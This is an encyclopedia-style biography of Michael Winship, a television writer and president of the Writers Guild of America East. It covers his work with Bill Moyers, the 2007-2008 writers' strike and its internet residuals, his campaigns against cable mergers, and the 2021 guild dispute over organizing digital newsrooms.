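# Michael Winship: television writer, journalist and president of the Writers Guild of America East

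## Television writing, the work with Bill Moyers and political commentary

Michael Winship is an American television writer and political columnist. He spent much of his later career as senior writer to Bill Moyers, who had been President Lyndon Johnson's press secretary before making public affairs series for PBS, the American public television network. For most of the years he wrote with Moyers, Winship was also president of the Writers Guild of America East (WGAE, or the Guild East), the New York-based union of film, television, news and online writers. He served five terms from 2007 to 2017, according to Next TV's *Michael Winship Stepping Down as Writers Guild East President*, and another from 2021 to 2023.

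American screenwriters have two unions, the Writers Guild of America East and the larger Writers Guild of America West (WGAW), based in Los Angeles. Writers generally join one or the other depending on which side of the Mississippi they live on. In early 2008 the East had about 4,000 of some 12,000 members, according to *Give This Man a Pencil*, a New York Times profile of Winship (Finn, 2008). The guilds jointly negotiate the Minimum Basic Agreement (MBA) with the Alliance of Motion Picture and Television Producers (AMPTP), which represents the studios and streaming companies. The MBA normally runs for three years and sets minimum pay and working terms. It governs almost all film and entertainment writing, according to Eggerton in *WGA East Names Mona Mangan's Successor*, while news writers at networks such as ABC and CBS have their own contracts. The MBA also provides for residuals, the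 payments writers receive when a company shows or distributes their work again. Residuals matter a great deal because roughly half the members are between paying projects at any given time, as Finn reported. Members of the Guild East elect a governing Council, with some seats for freelance writers and some for staff employees, and a president, who serves a two-year term without pay. An executive director negotiates the contracts and manages the staff, so a president can keep writing television for a living, as Winship did.

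### From Canandaigua to public television

Winship grew up in Canandaigua, a small town in the Finger Lakes region of New York, and studied government at Georgetown University in Washington. Accounts differ on whether he finished. Crain's New York, which Adweek's *WGA East President Michael Winship* quotes, wrote that he graduated and expected to become a political operative, until he burned out working on George McGovern's 1972 presidential campaign. Finn wrote that he dropped out around 1971 for financial reasons, went into public relations and then worked for McGovern. Finn's version fits the dates better, because Winship was 56 in February 2008 and so was 20 or 21 during the McGovern campaign, which is young to have already graduated.

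In 1974 he came to New York as a publicist for Channel 13, the city's public television station. His clients included Monty Python and Robert MacNeil and Jim Lehrer, whose nightly program became the PBS NewsHour. He stayed in publicity for a few years and has freelanced since 1985. Random House published his book *Television*, a history of the medium, in 1988.

Winship drew up the fullest list of his credits himself, for the Writers Guild of America, East's *2021 Candidate Statements* (2021), when he was running for president again. He did not date the older work or specify whether he was writer, producer or both on each title. The programs' own dates give a rough idea of when he worked on them. *3-2-1 Contact*, a children's science series, ran from 1980 to 1988, and *Square One TV*, which taught mathematics through sketches and songs, ran from 1987 to 1992. Both were made by the Children's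 Television Workshop, the company behind *Sesame Street*, and the Guild's press release *Demos Welcomes Writers Guild East President Michael Winship as Senior Writing Fellow* (2011) lists the Workshop among his past employers. *My Sergei*, a television film about the figure skater Sergei Grinkov, aired on CBS in 1998. Winship also listed *In Performance at the White House*, a PBS series of concerts. Finn added the documentary series *Smithsonian World* and *NOVA*, and *Mancini and Friends*.

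By his own account, Winship's last jobs before his first presidency were as an editorial producer at New York Times Television, the newspaper's production arm, in 2004 and 2005, and as co-producer of *Baghdad Diary* for the History Channel in 2007. His freelance work was varied but leaned strongly toward public television. He criticized commercial television, telling Finn that reality television was "schlock" and that deregulation under President Reagan had lowered the industry's standards, though he added that he still loved the medium.

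He was also writing about politics well before he wrote for a political program. From 2002 he produced a weekly column for GateHouse News Service, which supplied it to nearly 400 daily and weekly newspapers. The column had no title, but he told Finn he would call it Peripheral Vision if it had one.

### Senior writer to Bill Moyers

Winship joined *Bill Moyers Journal*, a weekly PBS program, in 2008, but he had worked with Moyers before. Finn called him a longtime collaborator of Moyers's in February of that year, and Eggerton credited him with work on *Now with Bill Moyers*, a PBS news program that began in 2002. Winship left *Now* off his 2021 list, but his awards support Eggerton's trade report. Finn reported that he won a Writers Guild Award in 2004 for "Wall Street Scoundrels." In 2021 Winship counted three Writers Guild Awards in all, and Common Dreams' *Michael Winship*, a biography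 from about the same time, puts the number he shared with Moyers at three. If both counts are right, he shared the 2004 award with Moyers, and "Wall Street Scoundrels" was work with Moyers from the years when *Now* was on the air.

Winship moved to the *Journal* at a convenient time. The writers' strike that had taken up the first months of his presidency ended in February 2008, and he was telling reporters that he needed a job. Moyers was the program's managing editor and host. Winship's part shows most clearly in the commentaries, short opinion essays that both men signed in print and that ran as columns in many left-leaning outlets. *Michael Winship*, his author page at Mother Jones, lists three of them, two plainly on health care. On air, the essays appeared to be by Moyers alone. PBS presented *The Health Care Lobby* (Moyers, 2009), for example, simply as "a Bill Moyers essay."

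An essay published under the program's name on July 10, 2009, illustrates the method. Congress was then drafting President Obama's health care reform, and the main dispute was over the "public plan" or "public option," a government-run insurance plan that would compete with private ones. In *Some Choice Words For "The Select Few"*, Moyers and Winship (2009) described health policy as "insider heaven." They began by reporting that three out of four of the big health care firms lobbying Congress had former members of Congress or former government staff on the payroll, more than 350 people altogether, and that the industry was spending over $1.4 million a day. They then noted that Nancy-Ann DeParle, who directed health reform for the White House, had sat on the boards of several major health care corporations. Obama had pushed hard for the public option, they wrote, but many people feared he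 was wavering, and they pointed to what his chief of staff, Rahm Emanuel, had said about it that week.

The essay relies on figures that are specific and checkable, but the inference it draws from them is looser. Moyers and Winship wrote that all these firms were fighting to prevent a public plan, yet their own reporting elsewhere gives a more mixed picture of what the lobbyists wanted. Another of their joint columns, *Health Industry, Right-Wingers Will Stop at Nothing to Derail Reform*, lists what the drug companies had won from the Senate Finance Committee, and the public plan is not on the list. The companies had kept out cheaper drugs from Canada and stopped the federal government from negotiating directly over the prices that Medicare, the public insurance program for older Americans, pays for medicines. In a different committee, the biotechnology industry had secured twelve years of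 protection from generic competition. Moyers and Winship joked that Harry and Louise, the fictional couple from the insurance industry's advertisements against President Clinton's health plan in the 1990s, might be happier this time because they were in on the deal.

Later events supported the second column. The Affordable Care Act of 2010 made the twelve-year term law and included no public option, and Medicare did not gain the power to negotiate drug prices until 2022.

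Moyers and Winship would have liked to go further than a public option. *Rx and the Single Payer*, a column of theirs that the magazine Socialist Viewpoint reprinted that summer, quotes a speech Obama gave to a union audience in 2003, when he was an Illinois state senator. He called himself a proponent of single-payer health care, in which the government, rather than insurance companies, pays doctors and hospitals directly. He also said that it might not come at once, because Democrats first had to win back the White House and Congress. They had done so by 2009, and Moyers and Winship used Obama's own words to argue for single payer. They also claimed that polls consistently showed Americans in favor by as much as two to one. That claim is too strong, because support varies a good deal with the wording of the question and drops when pollsters mention higher taxes or the loss of private insurance.

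Conservatives had questioned since *Now* whether this kind of commentary was a proper use of public television. American law requires objectivity and balance in controversial programs that receive federal broadcasting money. In 2003 Kenneth Tomlinson, the Republican chairman of the Corporation for Public Broadcasting, which distributes the money, complained to PBS that *Now* did not come close to meeting that requirement. The worry is reasonable. Viewers who disagree with a newspaper columnist can buy another paper, but they pay for public broadcasting through their taxes whether they watch it or not, and an essay that takes a side on a bill before Congress has no opposing essay in the same program.

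Moyers answered in a speech in St. Louis in May 2005. He argued that two guests trading opposed opinions do not add up to objectivity, and that his program had made enemies because of what it reported. A journalist who had worked at the PBS documentary series *Frontline* wrote in Common Dreams, a progressive news site, that PBS gave in to the complaints about *Now* by cutting the program from an hour to thirty minutes and adding three conservative shows, one of them hosted by Tucker Carlson. The journalist also recalled that in the early 1990s, senior producers at *Frontline* would order programs with a right-wing conclusion decided in advance, such as a denunciation of Fidel Castro, so that they had something to point to when Republicans attacked.

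This argument is persuasive as a defense of reporting, because a film about Castro can't correct errors in a documentary on the Iran-Contra scandal. It works less well for the 2009 essays, which were openly advocacy. A program from the other side is a fairly sensible remedy for one-sided opinion, and the conservative shows that so annoyed the Common Dreams writer look more like a fair answer than that writer allowed. Winship himself admired the more impartial tradition. When Lehrer died in 2020, Winship told Gorbman (2020), in *Canandaigua native who worked with Jim Lehrer remembers his friend*, that Lehrer had always been fair and evenhanded, and "as objective as you can be in this business."

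His peers liked the commentaries. According to the Guild's 2011 release, he had won a 2009 Emmy for writing and received nine Writers Guild Award nominations, winning in 2004 and 2009. He later won a third Writers Guild Award. His television work also earned Christopher, Western Heritage, Genesis and CableACE awards.

### The columns after the *Journal*

The *Journal* ended in 2010. In May 2011 Winship became a senior writing fellow at Demos, a progressive research center in New York, where his planned subjects included money in politics. He held the post until 2014. In June 2011 the New Press published *Bill Moyers Journal: The Conversation Continues*, a book he co-edited from the program. When Moyers returned to PBS with *Moyers & Company*, Winship was again senior writer, from 2012 to 2015 by his own dating. (The American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *Bill D. Moyers* dates the start of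 the series to 2011.) He also wrote and edited for the website BillMoyers.com from 2011 to 2017. There he wrote under his own name, with more room than in a broadcast essay, on subjects that included media mergers, Wall Street and, one Christmas, Frank Capra.

The Capra column is probably his most widely read. BillMoyers.com published it in December 2014, Common Dreams (2014) ran it on Christmas Eve, and In These Times has since reprinted it as a holiday favorite. In *When 'It's a Wonderful Life' Was Accused of Being Communist Propaganda*, Winship (2014) wrote that he grew up about 27 miles west of Seneca Falls, which claims to be the model for the film's Bedford Falls, and he thought the claim had considerable merit. In the film, George Bailey, who runs a small building and loan, defends the town against Henry Potter, a banker and slumlord. Winship quoted an FBI memorandum, which he dated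 to 1947, on Communist influence in Hollywood. Informants had told the bureau that the screenwriters Frances Goodrich and Albert Hackett ate lunch daily with known Communists, and that making the banker the most hated man in the picture was a common Communist trick.

Winship also wrote that a group including the novelist Ayn Rand had given the bureau its tools for analyzing films, on the theory that Communists slipped small bits of propaganda into innocent stories. In October 1947, a former Communist named John Charles Moffitt defended the film before the House Un-American Activities Committee. Moffitt said that bankers were too often cast as villains, but that this picture showed people could use money kindly as well as cruelly. Winship concluded that the foreclosures and bank bailouts that began in 2007 had vindicated the portrait of Potter "a thousand fold," and that there were still plenty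 of Potters about.

The history is mostly accurate. Snopes' *Did the FBI Once Deem 'It's a Wonderful Life' Communist Propaganda?* rated the general story "Mostly True" because agents listed the film among pictures containing Communist propaganda in a 1949 update to a report, but the FBI never formally declared it to be propaganda. Winship had written only that the film "fell under suspicion," which the FBI evidence supports. He said the same of the House committee, but the evidence there is thinner, since the only testimony he quoted was a defense. The column is also a little awkward to read next to the one on health lobbyists. The informants judged Goodrich and Hackett by the people they ate lunch with, much as Moyers and Winship had judged DeParle by the boards she sat on. A corporate directorship is a much better reason for suspicion than a shared lunch, because it involves money and is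 on the public record, but it doesn't show what DeParle did in office.

Winship wrote about another investigation in March 2017, this time siding with the FBI. Its director, James Comey, had just told the House Intelligence Committee that since the previous July agents had been looking into whether members of Donald Trump's campaign colluded with Russia's interference in the 2016 election. In a column that ran at Common Dreams (2017), Winship complained that the committee's Republicans, under their chairman Devin Nunes, had spent the hearing on leaks to the press rather than on what the leaks revealed. He wanted a prosecutor and a full inquiry, but wrote that even with both, a free and independent press "may be the only real way" to reach the truth. Comey and Michael Rogers, the head of the National Security Agency, had declined to answer many questions, but he thought reporters could learn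 from the questions where to look. NationofChange's version of the column, *'There's a smell of treason in the air'* (2017), cites a story that McClatchy, a newspaper group, had published that same evening. Toward the end, Winship took up a comparison made at the hearing between the hacking of the Democratic National Committee and the Watergate break-in of 1972.

Watergate is the obvious precedent for trusting reporters, and it probably led Winship to expect too much of them. Two months after his column, the Justice Department appointed a special counsel, Robert Mueller, whose office used subpoenas and indictments and produced the fullest account. Mueller reported in 2019 that Russia had interfered in a sweeping fashion and that the investigation had not established a conspiracy with the Trump campaign. Newspapers had uncovered many of the facts first, but they could not compel anyone to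 testify and could not have settled the central question. Winship had qualified his claim with "may," but In These Times gave the column an even bolder headline, that only a free press could get to the bottom of the scandal.

Winship says he became a senior writing fellow at Common Dreams in 2018, and he continued to contribute to BillMoyers.com. The site's index, *All Posts by Michael Winship*, includes a November 2019 piece urging public television to carry the House impeachment hearings live and repeat them in prime time, so that people who worked during the day could watch and judge for themselves. Two days later he demanded that the repeats air on regular local stations and not just online. This view of public television's purpose differs from the one behind his 2009 essays, and Tomlinson would have found it harder to fault. In 2020 he wrote about masks, the killing of George Floyd and,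 that August, what he saw as an attempt by Trump and the postmaster general to wreck voting by mail. He also paid tribute on the site to Walter Bernstein, a screenwriter whom the studios had blacklisted in the years after the Capra affair. The last of his 2021 credits is a documentary, *The Power of Protest*, then in post-production. Moyers died in June 2025. *Remembering acclaimed public TV journalist Bill Moyers* (Bennett, Jacobson and Norris, 2025) marked his death on the NewsHour, the program Winship had once publicized.

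## First presidency and the 2007-2008 strike

Before he led the Guild East, Winship chaired its awards committee from 1989 to 2004 and sat on its Council for several years, by his own account in the Writers Guild of America, East candidate statements of 2021. Members elected him president in September 2007, two months before film and television writers went on strike.

Winship's predecessor, Chris Albers, had spent his term repairing relations with the Guild West. Winship later said in a Writers Guild of America, East press release that this work had "reaped enormous benefits" during the strike, when Albers served as a strike captain and go-between. Albers had also brought *The Daily Show* and *The Colbert Report* into the union, so two of New York's best-known comedy programs lost their writers when the strike began.

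### The strike over internet pay

The old MBA expired on October 31, 2007, and writers began picketing on November 5. Its residuals covered reruns on broadcast and cable television, but not programs distributed over the internet or cell phones. Patric Verrone, the president of the Guild West, argued that writers deserved a share whenever their work earned the companies money. The studios were reluctant to sign a binding deal because they thought it was too soon to know which digital format would succeed, according to the Wall Street Journal, as cited by Boston College (2007), where Verrone had studied law.

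The studios were right that nobody knew in 2007 whether viewers would come to prefer buying episodes from Apple's iTunes store or watching them free with advertisements on a network's website. But that uncertainty was a better argument for paying writers a percentage than for paying them nothing, since a percentage would cost the studios little if the market failed.

Writers had also heard the argument before. In 1985, when videotapes were expensive and few people bought them, the guilds accepted a residual of 0.3% of the first million dollars of reported gross and 0.36% after that. Tapes became cheap, DVDs replaced them, and home video grew into the studios' largest source of revenue, but the rate stayed the same. Many writers concluded that if they accepted a poor rate while a market was small, they would still have it after the market grew.

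The guilds also wanted to double the DVD rate and to extend the MBA to reality television and more animation. Their negotiators withdrew the DVD proposal the night before the strike, hoping to avert it, and Verrone announced in January that they had dropped reality and animation too. That left internet pay as the writers' main demand.

### What the writers won

On February 9, 2008, Winship and Verrone announced a tentative deal in a letter to the members of both guilds, which the strike captains' blog United Hollywood (2008) posted. They recalled that less than six months earlier the AMPTP had wanted to tie residuals to profits, put off all internet pay in favor of a study, and impose 39 pages of cuts to existing terms. Now, they wrote, writers had internet residuals and no cuts. In a passage that the Los Angeles Times (2008) published, they admitted that the agreement was "neither perfect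 nor perhaps all that we deserve." They wrote that fighting seven conglomerates was exhausting the members and that a longer strike would not win enough to justify the risk.

Comparing the settlement with the companies' opening offer makes the writers' gains look larger, because companies ask for more than they expect to get. A stricter comparison is with the contract that the Directors Guild of America signed with the same companies in January, without a strike. The writers did no better than the directors on downloads. The Directors Guild had already secured rates of 0.7% for television and 0.65% for film above a certain number of sales. It had also won the principle that residuals should be a share of "distributor's gross," meaning everything the distributor receives for the program. The home video formula used "producer's gross," which left more room for argument over the accounts.

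Next TV's *Tentative WGA Pact Sets New-Media Residuals* reprinted the guilds' own summary of the terms. The main percentages were these:

| Use online | Residual, as a share of distributor's gross |
|---|---|
| Download rental | 1.2% |
| Television episode sold as a download | 0.36% on the first 100,000 sales, then 0.7% |
| Film sold as a download | 0.36% on the first 50,000 sales, then 0.65% |
| Film made after July 1, 1971, streamed free with advertising | 1.2% |
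| Older television program, mostly from after 1977, streamed free with advertising | 2% |

The payments were small. If a distributor took in $1.40 for each episode sold, the writer would receive about $504 for the first 100,000 sales and about $980 for each further 100,000. The lower rate, 0.36%, was also the top rate in the home video formula that writers had sworn never to accept again. It still applied to every title that did not sell well.

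A company could stream an episode of a new prime-time network program without paying a residual for 17 days, or 24 days in a show's first season. In the first two years of the contract, it then owed a fixed fee for each 26-week period of streaming, up to a maximum of two periods. For an hour-long program, the fee per period was $654 in the first year and $677 in the second. In the third year, the writer would instead get 2% of distributor's gross. The Daily Herald singled this out as an improvement on the directors' deal, which stayed at a flat rate.

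The improvement was smaller than it sounds because, for that first year of streaming, the contract assumed a distributor's gross of $40,000 per period for an hour-long program, so the writer received $800 however well the episode did. After that year, payment depended on actual revenue.

The deal also covered work that companies commissioned for the internet. The MBA would apply if the writer had professional credits, if the program derived from one the MBA already covered, or if the budget passed any of three thresholds, the lowest of which was $15,000 a minute. Writers of original internet programs got pension and health contributions and protection under the union's rules on credits, but their initial pay remained negotiable, with no minimum.

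### The New York meeting and the votes

Members met on both coasts on the day of the letter. In Manhattan, more than 500 writers gathered for two and a half hours at the Crowne Plaza Hotel. According to the Los Angeles Times' *New York writers rally behind ‘significant moment’*, Winship phoned Verrone afterward with the details. He told the paper that members had mostly "wanted to have the math explained to them," and that the overwhelming majority supported the contract. He said the guilds had struck over new media and distributor's gross and had made advances on both.

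Others at the meeting were more excited than Winship. Terry George, a screenwriter on the negotiating committee, told the room that writers had defeated a tradition of cuts going back to 1981, when President Reagan fired striking air traffic controllers. The filmmaker Michael Moore said the union had not given back a single thing. Writers had kept all their existing terms, though they had dropped several of their demands. Bill Scheft, who wrote for David Letterman, thought the mood was largely positive but cautioned that this was only the East. About 3,000 people attended the larger meeting at the Shrine Auditorium in Los Angeles.

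Much of the criticism concerned how the strike would end. Digital Media Law (2008), a blog with a source at one of the closed meetings, reported that some writers felt pressured or even manipulated by their leaders over a resolution to return to work. Warren Leight, who ran *Law & Order: Criminal Intent*, told the Los Angeles Times that some people did not want to call off the strike before members had voted on the contract. This was a sensible worry, because writers who were back at work could not easily threaten to strike for better terms.

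The leaders gave way, at least in part. In *WGAE President Michael Winship’s Letter on Contract Approval and Strike Status* (2008), Winship told members on February 11 that the Council and the Guild West's board had "heard your voices" and would let members vote separately on whether to end the strike before ratification. He reminded them that they were still on strike until the votes were counted.

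The terms also drew objections. Socialist Worker's *Writers win gains from studios* criticized the two-year wait for a percentage on new streamed programs. The screenwriter and guild member John August wrote in *The deal* (2008) that the only question was whether the deal was good enough to accept, and that emotion should play no part in the answer.

On February 12, 2008, 92.5% of voters chose to end the strike, which had lasted 100 days. Two weeks later, 93.6% voted to ratify the contract. The Writers Guild of America, East's *Writers Guild Members Overwhelmingly Ratify New Contract* (2008) gives the total as 4,060 votes. The strike had involved about 10,000 writers, so many of them did not vote on the contract.

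Verrone was the more prominent of the two presidents throughout. He led the larger guild, announced the strike and made the boldest claims for its outcome. The New York Sun's *Writers Guild Backs Labor Deal* reported that he called the contract the best the guild had bargained for in 30 years. Winship, who had been in office for only two months when the strike began, contributed by keeping the Guild East united behind a joint position and explaining it to members. This mattered because the companies would have gained a great deal from a split.

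Whether the strike was worth it depends partly on what the directors would have won if writers had stayed at work. In a little over two months of picketing, the AMPTP had gone from proposing a study to paying directors internet residuals. The strike probably helped bring about both contracts, and if so, comparing the writers' contract with the directors' understates what the writers achieved. But the AMPTP estimated that writers and crew members lost $342.8 million in wages, a high cost that fell partly on crew members, who had no vote.

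The rule on internet programs mattered more than the download rates. When Netflix and Amazon began making their own series, they had to hire under guild contracts, and by 2021 nearly half of television employment was on streaming series, according to the Writers Guild of America. The guilds have called this foresight, with some justification. But the 2008 contract only gave them coverage of internet programs, and they needed later negotiations to set minimum pay for expensive subscription series.

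The dispute continued a little longer for the Guild East, which sued ABC and Corday Productions in April 2008, alleging that they had kept replacement writers on two soap operas instead of taking back the strikers. That year the Sidney Hillman Foundation, which honors journalism and public service in the cause of social justice, gave both guilds its UNITE HERE Officers' Award "for their historic victory and the solidarity it inspired," as listed in History News Network's *David Brody*. Winship later listed the award on his résumé as the "Founders Award," received jointly with the president of the Guild West.

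### Re-elections and a new executive director

In 2008 the Guild East also hired a new executive director, Lowell Peterson, to succeed Mona Mangan, who was leaving after 29 years. Peterson was a labor lawyer whose clients had included the United Auto Workers and the AFL-CIO, the main American federation of unions. Eggerton reported that he arrived at a fairly calm time, with the MBA ratified and long negotiations over news writers at ABC and CBS recently finished. Peterson and Winship worked together for the next nine years and often signed public statements jointly.

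Winship ran unopposed in 2009, when the Guild received 427 valid ballots (Writers Guild of America, East, 2009), and again in 2011. One in ten eligible members voted in 2011, which the Guild described as an increase and attributed to online voting (Writers Guild of America, East, 2011). On the same day, Verrone tried to regain the presidency of the Guild West but lost to Chris Keyser, a relative unknown, by 60% to nearly 40% (Los Angeles Times, *Writers Guild of America, West elects Chris Keyser as president*, 2011).

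Winship won further terms in 2013 and 2015. His long run suggests that few members were unhappy enough to challenge him, but so few people voted that it is weak evidence of how strongly the rest supported him. By the end of 2017, the Guild had also given him its Richard B. Jablow Award for devoted service, named after a Guild founder who wrote its constitution and was its first lawyer.

### The case against cable mergers

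Between contract negotiations, Winship campaigned against mergers in the cable industry. The first was Comcast's purchase of NBC Universal, which would give the country's largest cable company control of a major program producer. In October 2010, he and Peterson told the officials reviewing the deal in a letter that investigative reporting had almost disappeared from commercial television news and that the merger could make things worse, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Writers Guild worries about news degradation under Comcast-NBC Universal* (2010).

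As a remedy, Winship proposed a large increase in public funding for public affairs programs on public television. According to The Hill's *Writers Guild wants Comcast cash for public programming*, he argued that this would free journalists to choose stories for their news value rather than their ratings. The money would also have funded the kind of program he wrote for a living with Moyers, which is a reason to discount his argument a little but not to reject it. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates broadcasting and cable, approved the merger in 2011, with only Commissioner Michael Copps voting against it.

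In February 2014 Comcast offered more than $45 billion for Time Warner Cable, another large operator. In his column on the bid, *Former FCC Commissioner Warns of Internet Crisis* (2014), Winship mostly passes on an open letter by Copps. Copps wrote that the FCC seldom rejected a merger, and that each approval encouraged the next. He expected the same companies to shape the internet. Without rules requiring them to treat all traffic equally, he warned, they could put the most desirable news behind expensive tiers, or block a report on their own bad customer service.

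The Guild East also opposed the bid. In its *Statement on Comcast/NBCUniversal’s takeover of Time Warner Cable*, it accused Comcast of thwarting writer-producers at Peacock Productions, an NBC Universal company, who were trying to bargain for basic protections.

The companies had a good answer to concerns about prices. Suciu (2015) explained in *Charter-Time Warner deal reflects changing TV industry* that Comcast and Time Warner Cable rarely served the same areas, and that few cable companies competed with each other anywhere. A household with only one cable company available would still have one after the merger.

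That answer is much less convincing for the people who make programs. A household buys cable in one town, but a new channel or streaming service needs viewers across the country. A company that controls access to a large share of those viewers can demand better terms or favor its own programs. Copps wrote in Time in April 2015 that Justice Department staff reportedly feared the deal would reduce competition, and Comcast abandoned the bid that month.

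Charter Communications then agreed to buy Time Warner Cable for $56.7 billion and to take over a third operator, Bright House Networks. Peterson and Winship made their fullest case against this merger in February 2016, in Multichannel News' *Charter-TWC*. They wrote that the new company would control more than a third of the country's cable television and broadband markets, and that it and Comcast together would control almost 90% of its high-speed connections. They argued that Charter's close ties with Discovery Communications, the owner of 13 American cable networks, gave it a reason to favor Discovery's programs, and that independent writers and producers needed many possible buyers to get a fair price.

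This argument was stronger than the one about news quality, because the merger could hurt writers in this way even if no customer lost a choice of cable company. Regulators still approved the deal in May 2016, but the FCC partly met the objection by barring Charter for seven years from imposing data caps on its customers or charging online video services to connect to its network.

In January 2017 Peterson and Winship wrote an open letter to Ajit Pai, the FCC's new chairman, about the rules on equal treatment of internet traffic. The FCC repealed the rules that December. Regulators had allowed two of the three mergers Winship opposed, and the one that failed had also had far more powerful opponents than the Guild East.

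### Gawker and the end of the first presidency

The change that mattered most to the Guild's later history came from a group of 118 people at Gawker Media, which published Gawker, Jezebel, Deadspin and several other websites. In April 2015 Hamilton Nolan, a Gawker writer, announced that staff were planning to unionize, and they debated the idea publicly on the company's site. Gawker and the Guild East agreed to hold a secret ballot themselves rather than go through the National Labor Relations Board, the federal agency that normally runs such elections, according to Speed Matters' *Gawker Media*.

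On June 3, 107 of the 118 eligible employees voted, 80 in favor and 27 against. The International Business Times reported that Nick Denton, Gawker's founder, said he was pleased but had never expected his company to be the test case. Peterson spoke for the union in *Gawker Media Votes To Join WGAE* (2015), calling digital organizing "a real option, not an abstraction." The announcement included no comment from Winship, although he was president and had been writing for a website since 2011.

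Nolan (2026) recalled in *Hamilton Nolan* that Gawker was the first online news outlet to join the Guild East. Staff at Salon signed up in July, according to Poynter (2015), and those at Vice followed in August. Fortune (2015) suggested that many of these writers wanted the stability and pay of older media companies. The Guild East already represented network news writers, so they were not such strange recruits. But there were potentially a great many of them, and their numbers later divided the union and brought Winship back to office.

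Winship chose not to seek a sixth term in 2017. In September members elected Beau Willimon, the creator of the Netflix series *House of Cards*, to succeed him (*WGAE Announces 2017 Council Election Results*, 2017). That December the Guild named Hamilton Nolan the next winner of the Jablow Award and dedicated the honor to the hundreds of digital media workers who had unionized in two years (BroadwayWorld, *Hamilton Nolan to Receive WGA East's Richard B. Jablow Award*, 2017).

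Winship soon returned to union work. From 2017 to 2019 he chaired a policy group at the International Affiliation of Writers Guilds, which brings together screenwriters' unions from several countries. He won a freelance seat on the Guild East's Council in September 2018, according to TheWrap's *WGA East 2018 Council Election* (2018). He was still on the Council when he ran for president again in 2021.

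## The dispute over digital newsrooms, 2021-2022

Winship had approved of taking in Gawker's staff in 2015. Six years later the Guild had more than 1,700 members in digital news, about a quarter of the total, according to Gawker's *The Schism at the Writers Guild*. Gawker was not a neutral source, since its staff were joining the Guild again under new owners. Including the older broadcast newsrooms, the Guild counted 2,769 members in staff jobs and 3,897 freelancers, most of whom wrote for film and television.

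Freelancers depended on the MBA, while journalists had separate contracts, each with a single employer. If journalists became the majority, they could in principle decide what the Guild East asked of the studios without having to work under the resulting contract. Winship told Gawker that in 70 years freelance members had never been in a position to lose their majority on the Council. He accepted some responsibility for this, telling Flynn in the CNN report *Who gets to join a writers union?*, "I blamed myself among others." He said the leaders had hoped to increase membership a bit but had set off an "avalanche."

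### The pause

Early in 2021, a newsroom asked to join the union, and the Council voted not to organize it. Hamilton Nolan told Poynter (2021) that this had not happened before in his four years on the Council. The newsroom reportedly went next to the NewsGuild, the main union for newspaper journalists. Sara David, an editor at Vice, said in Study Hall's *Digest 8/16/2021* (2021) that the NewsGuild had also turned it away, for lack of resources.

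On July 29 the Council told members by email that Lowell Peterson, the executive director, had "put a pause on new digital targets" until the Guild had assessed its membership. It said this was because digital organizing had changed the ratio of news members to freelancers and took up a substantial part of the budget. Eight Council members, including Nolan, the labor reporter Kim Kelly and the comedy writer Josh Gondelman, replied within hours that the decision was the Council's and had nothing to do with money. They called it a conflict over "who belongs in the WGAE and who does not."

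The dissenters were probably right that the Council was responsible for the pause. The Council set the Guild's priorities, and Peterson had little reason to keep recruiting newsrooms that it might reject. But the pause was narrower than it seemed from the argument. Poynter reported that it did not cover podcasts, nonfiction television or campaigns already under way. In August, staff at the cable news channel MSNBC voted 141 to 58 to join the Guild, according to WGAE's *MSNBC Staff Employees Win NLRB Election to Unionize* (2021).

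### Two slates

The pause became the main issue in that summer's elections. Winship ran for president, for two years only, leading a ticket called Inclusion and Experience. In his candidate statement to the Writers Guild of America, East, he wrote that "we need to pause and consider where we're heading" and that the full membership should debate the Guild's "future identity and purpose." The ticket also promised gains in the next MBA and a more diverse Council, and seven of its twelve candidates were people of color. More than 200 members endorsed it, including Norman Lear, Tony Kushner and Winship's successor as president, Beau Willimon. One endorser, the television writer Kashana Cauley, told Gawker that she had taken the ticket for a diversity initiative and withdrew her support when she learned it wanted to restrict news organizing.

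Some of the ticket's leaders were considering a split, and one option, according to TheWrap's *Why WGA East’s Digital News Organizing Spree May End Under New Leadership*, was to move digital members into a separate union. Christopher Kyle, the candidate for secretary-treasurer, called the number of digital members "an existential threat to the guild," according to Robb's (2022) Deadline report, *WGA East Recommends Change To Its Constitution To “Fully Embrace” All Members*. David Simon, the creator of *The Wire* and a former newspaper reporter, thought that some newsrooms belonged in the NewsGuild. He wanted digital organizing to continue in some form, but argued in his candidate statement that unions work best when they concentrate on one industry. He claimed that the AFL-CIO had secured its future by organizing individual guilds instead of putting all workers in one union. This is only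 half right, because the unions that formed the CIO in the 1930s did so to organize everyone in an industry, whatever their trade.

The opposing Solidarity slate had seven candidates: three journalists (Nolan, Kelly and David) and four people from comedy and nonfiction television. Their platform began "Everyone deserves a union" and called growth "a vital part of our power." Nolan accused some Council members of promising aggressive digital organizing when they ran two years earlier, then voting against the newsroom that wanted to join. Gondelman made a more practical argument for screenwriters, telling Flynn that studios were already using the distinction between television and the internet to avoid paying fair rates for streaming work, and that the Guild would be short-sighted to make the same distinction.

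In *WGAE Tensions Reflect an Age-Old Clash of Labor Visions*, Paul described the quarrel as a clash between craft unionism, which protects a single trade partly by limiting who can enter it, and industrial unionism, which takes in everyone who works in an industry. He sided with Solidarity but thought Simon had a fair complaint that the digital campaign had delayed organizing in animation and podcasting, which were closer to the Guild's traditional work.

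Winship made the debate more bitter. In an August email to members, which Study Hall's *Digest 8/23/2021* (2021) quoted, he complained that digital members had responded to the Guild's "original generosity" with "dissension and factionalism," had "scant knowledge of our history" and wanted to take over the union for their own purposes. At about the same time, his running mate, Lisa Takeuchi Cullen, told CNN that none of this was the digital members' fault. That was fairer, since the Guild had spent six years inviting them to join.

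### Votes, dues and benefits

Winship's ticket said the news sectors were "now approaching 50%" of the membership. By the Guild's own count in August 2021, staff members made up about 42%. The higher figure depended on counting people whose newsrooms had voted to join but had no contract yet, such as about 500 employees of Hearst Magazines. Adding Hearst alone would have raised the share to about 46%, so the claim was a reasonable forecast but exaggerated the share at the time.

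Even with a majority of members, journalists would not have immediately gained a majority on the Council. The Guild divided seats between freelance and staff members according to a census every five years, and the next was due in 2022. Kelly told Gawker that the journalists would probably gain one of the Council's 21 seats, and might gain two. She did not mention that under the old constitution, members voted for Council seats in both categories. Journalists therefore already helped choose the people who represented screenwriters, which gave screenwriters a stronger reason for concern than the number of seats.

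Simon particularly feared that journalists on the Council would vote against a strike over the MBA because it would interrupt their own plans. There was little evidence for this. Gondelman pointed out that members outside the MBA had backed screenwriters in their recent fight with the talent agencies. Winship recalled that when some Council members proposed joining a general strike if Donald Trump refused to concede the 2020 election, the digital representatives argued that they should be exempt because their work was more important. Gawker described the same argument more mildly, as a point about reporters who might need to break news. Their position on a hypothetical political strike is weak evidence of how journalists would have voted on a strike over residuals.

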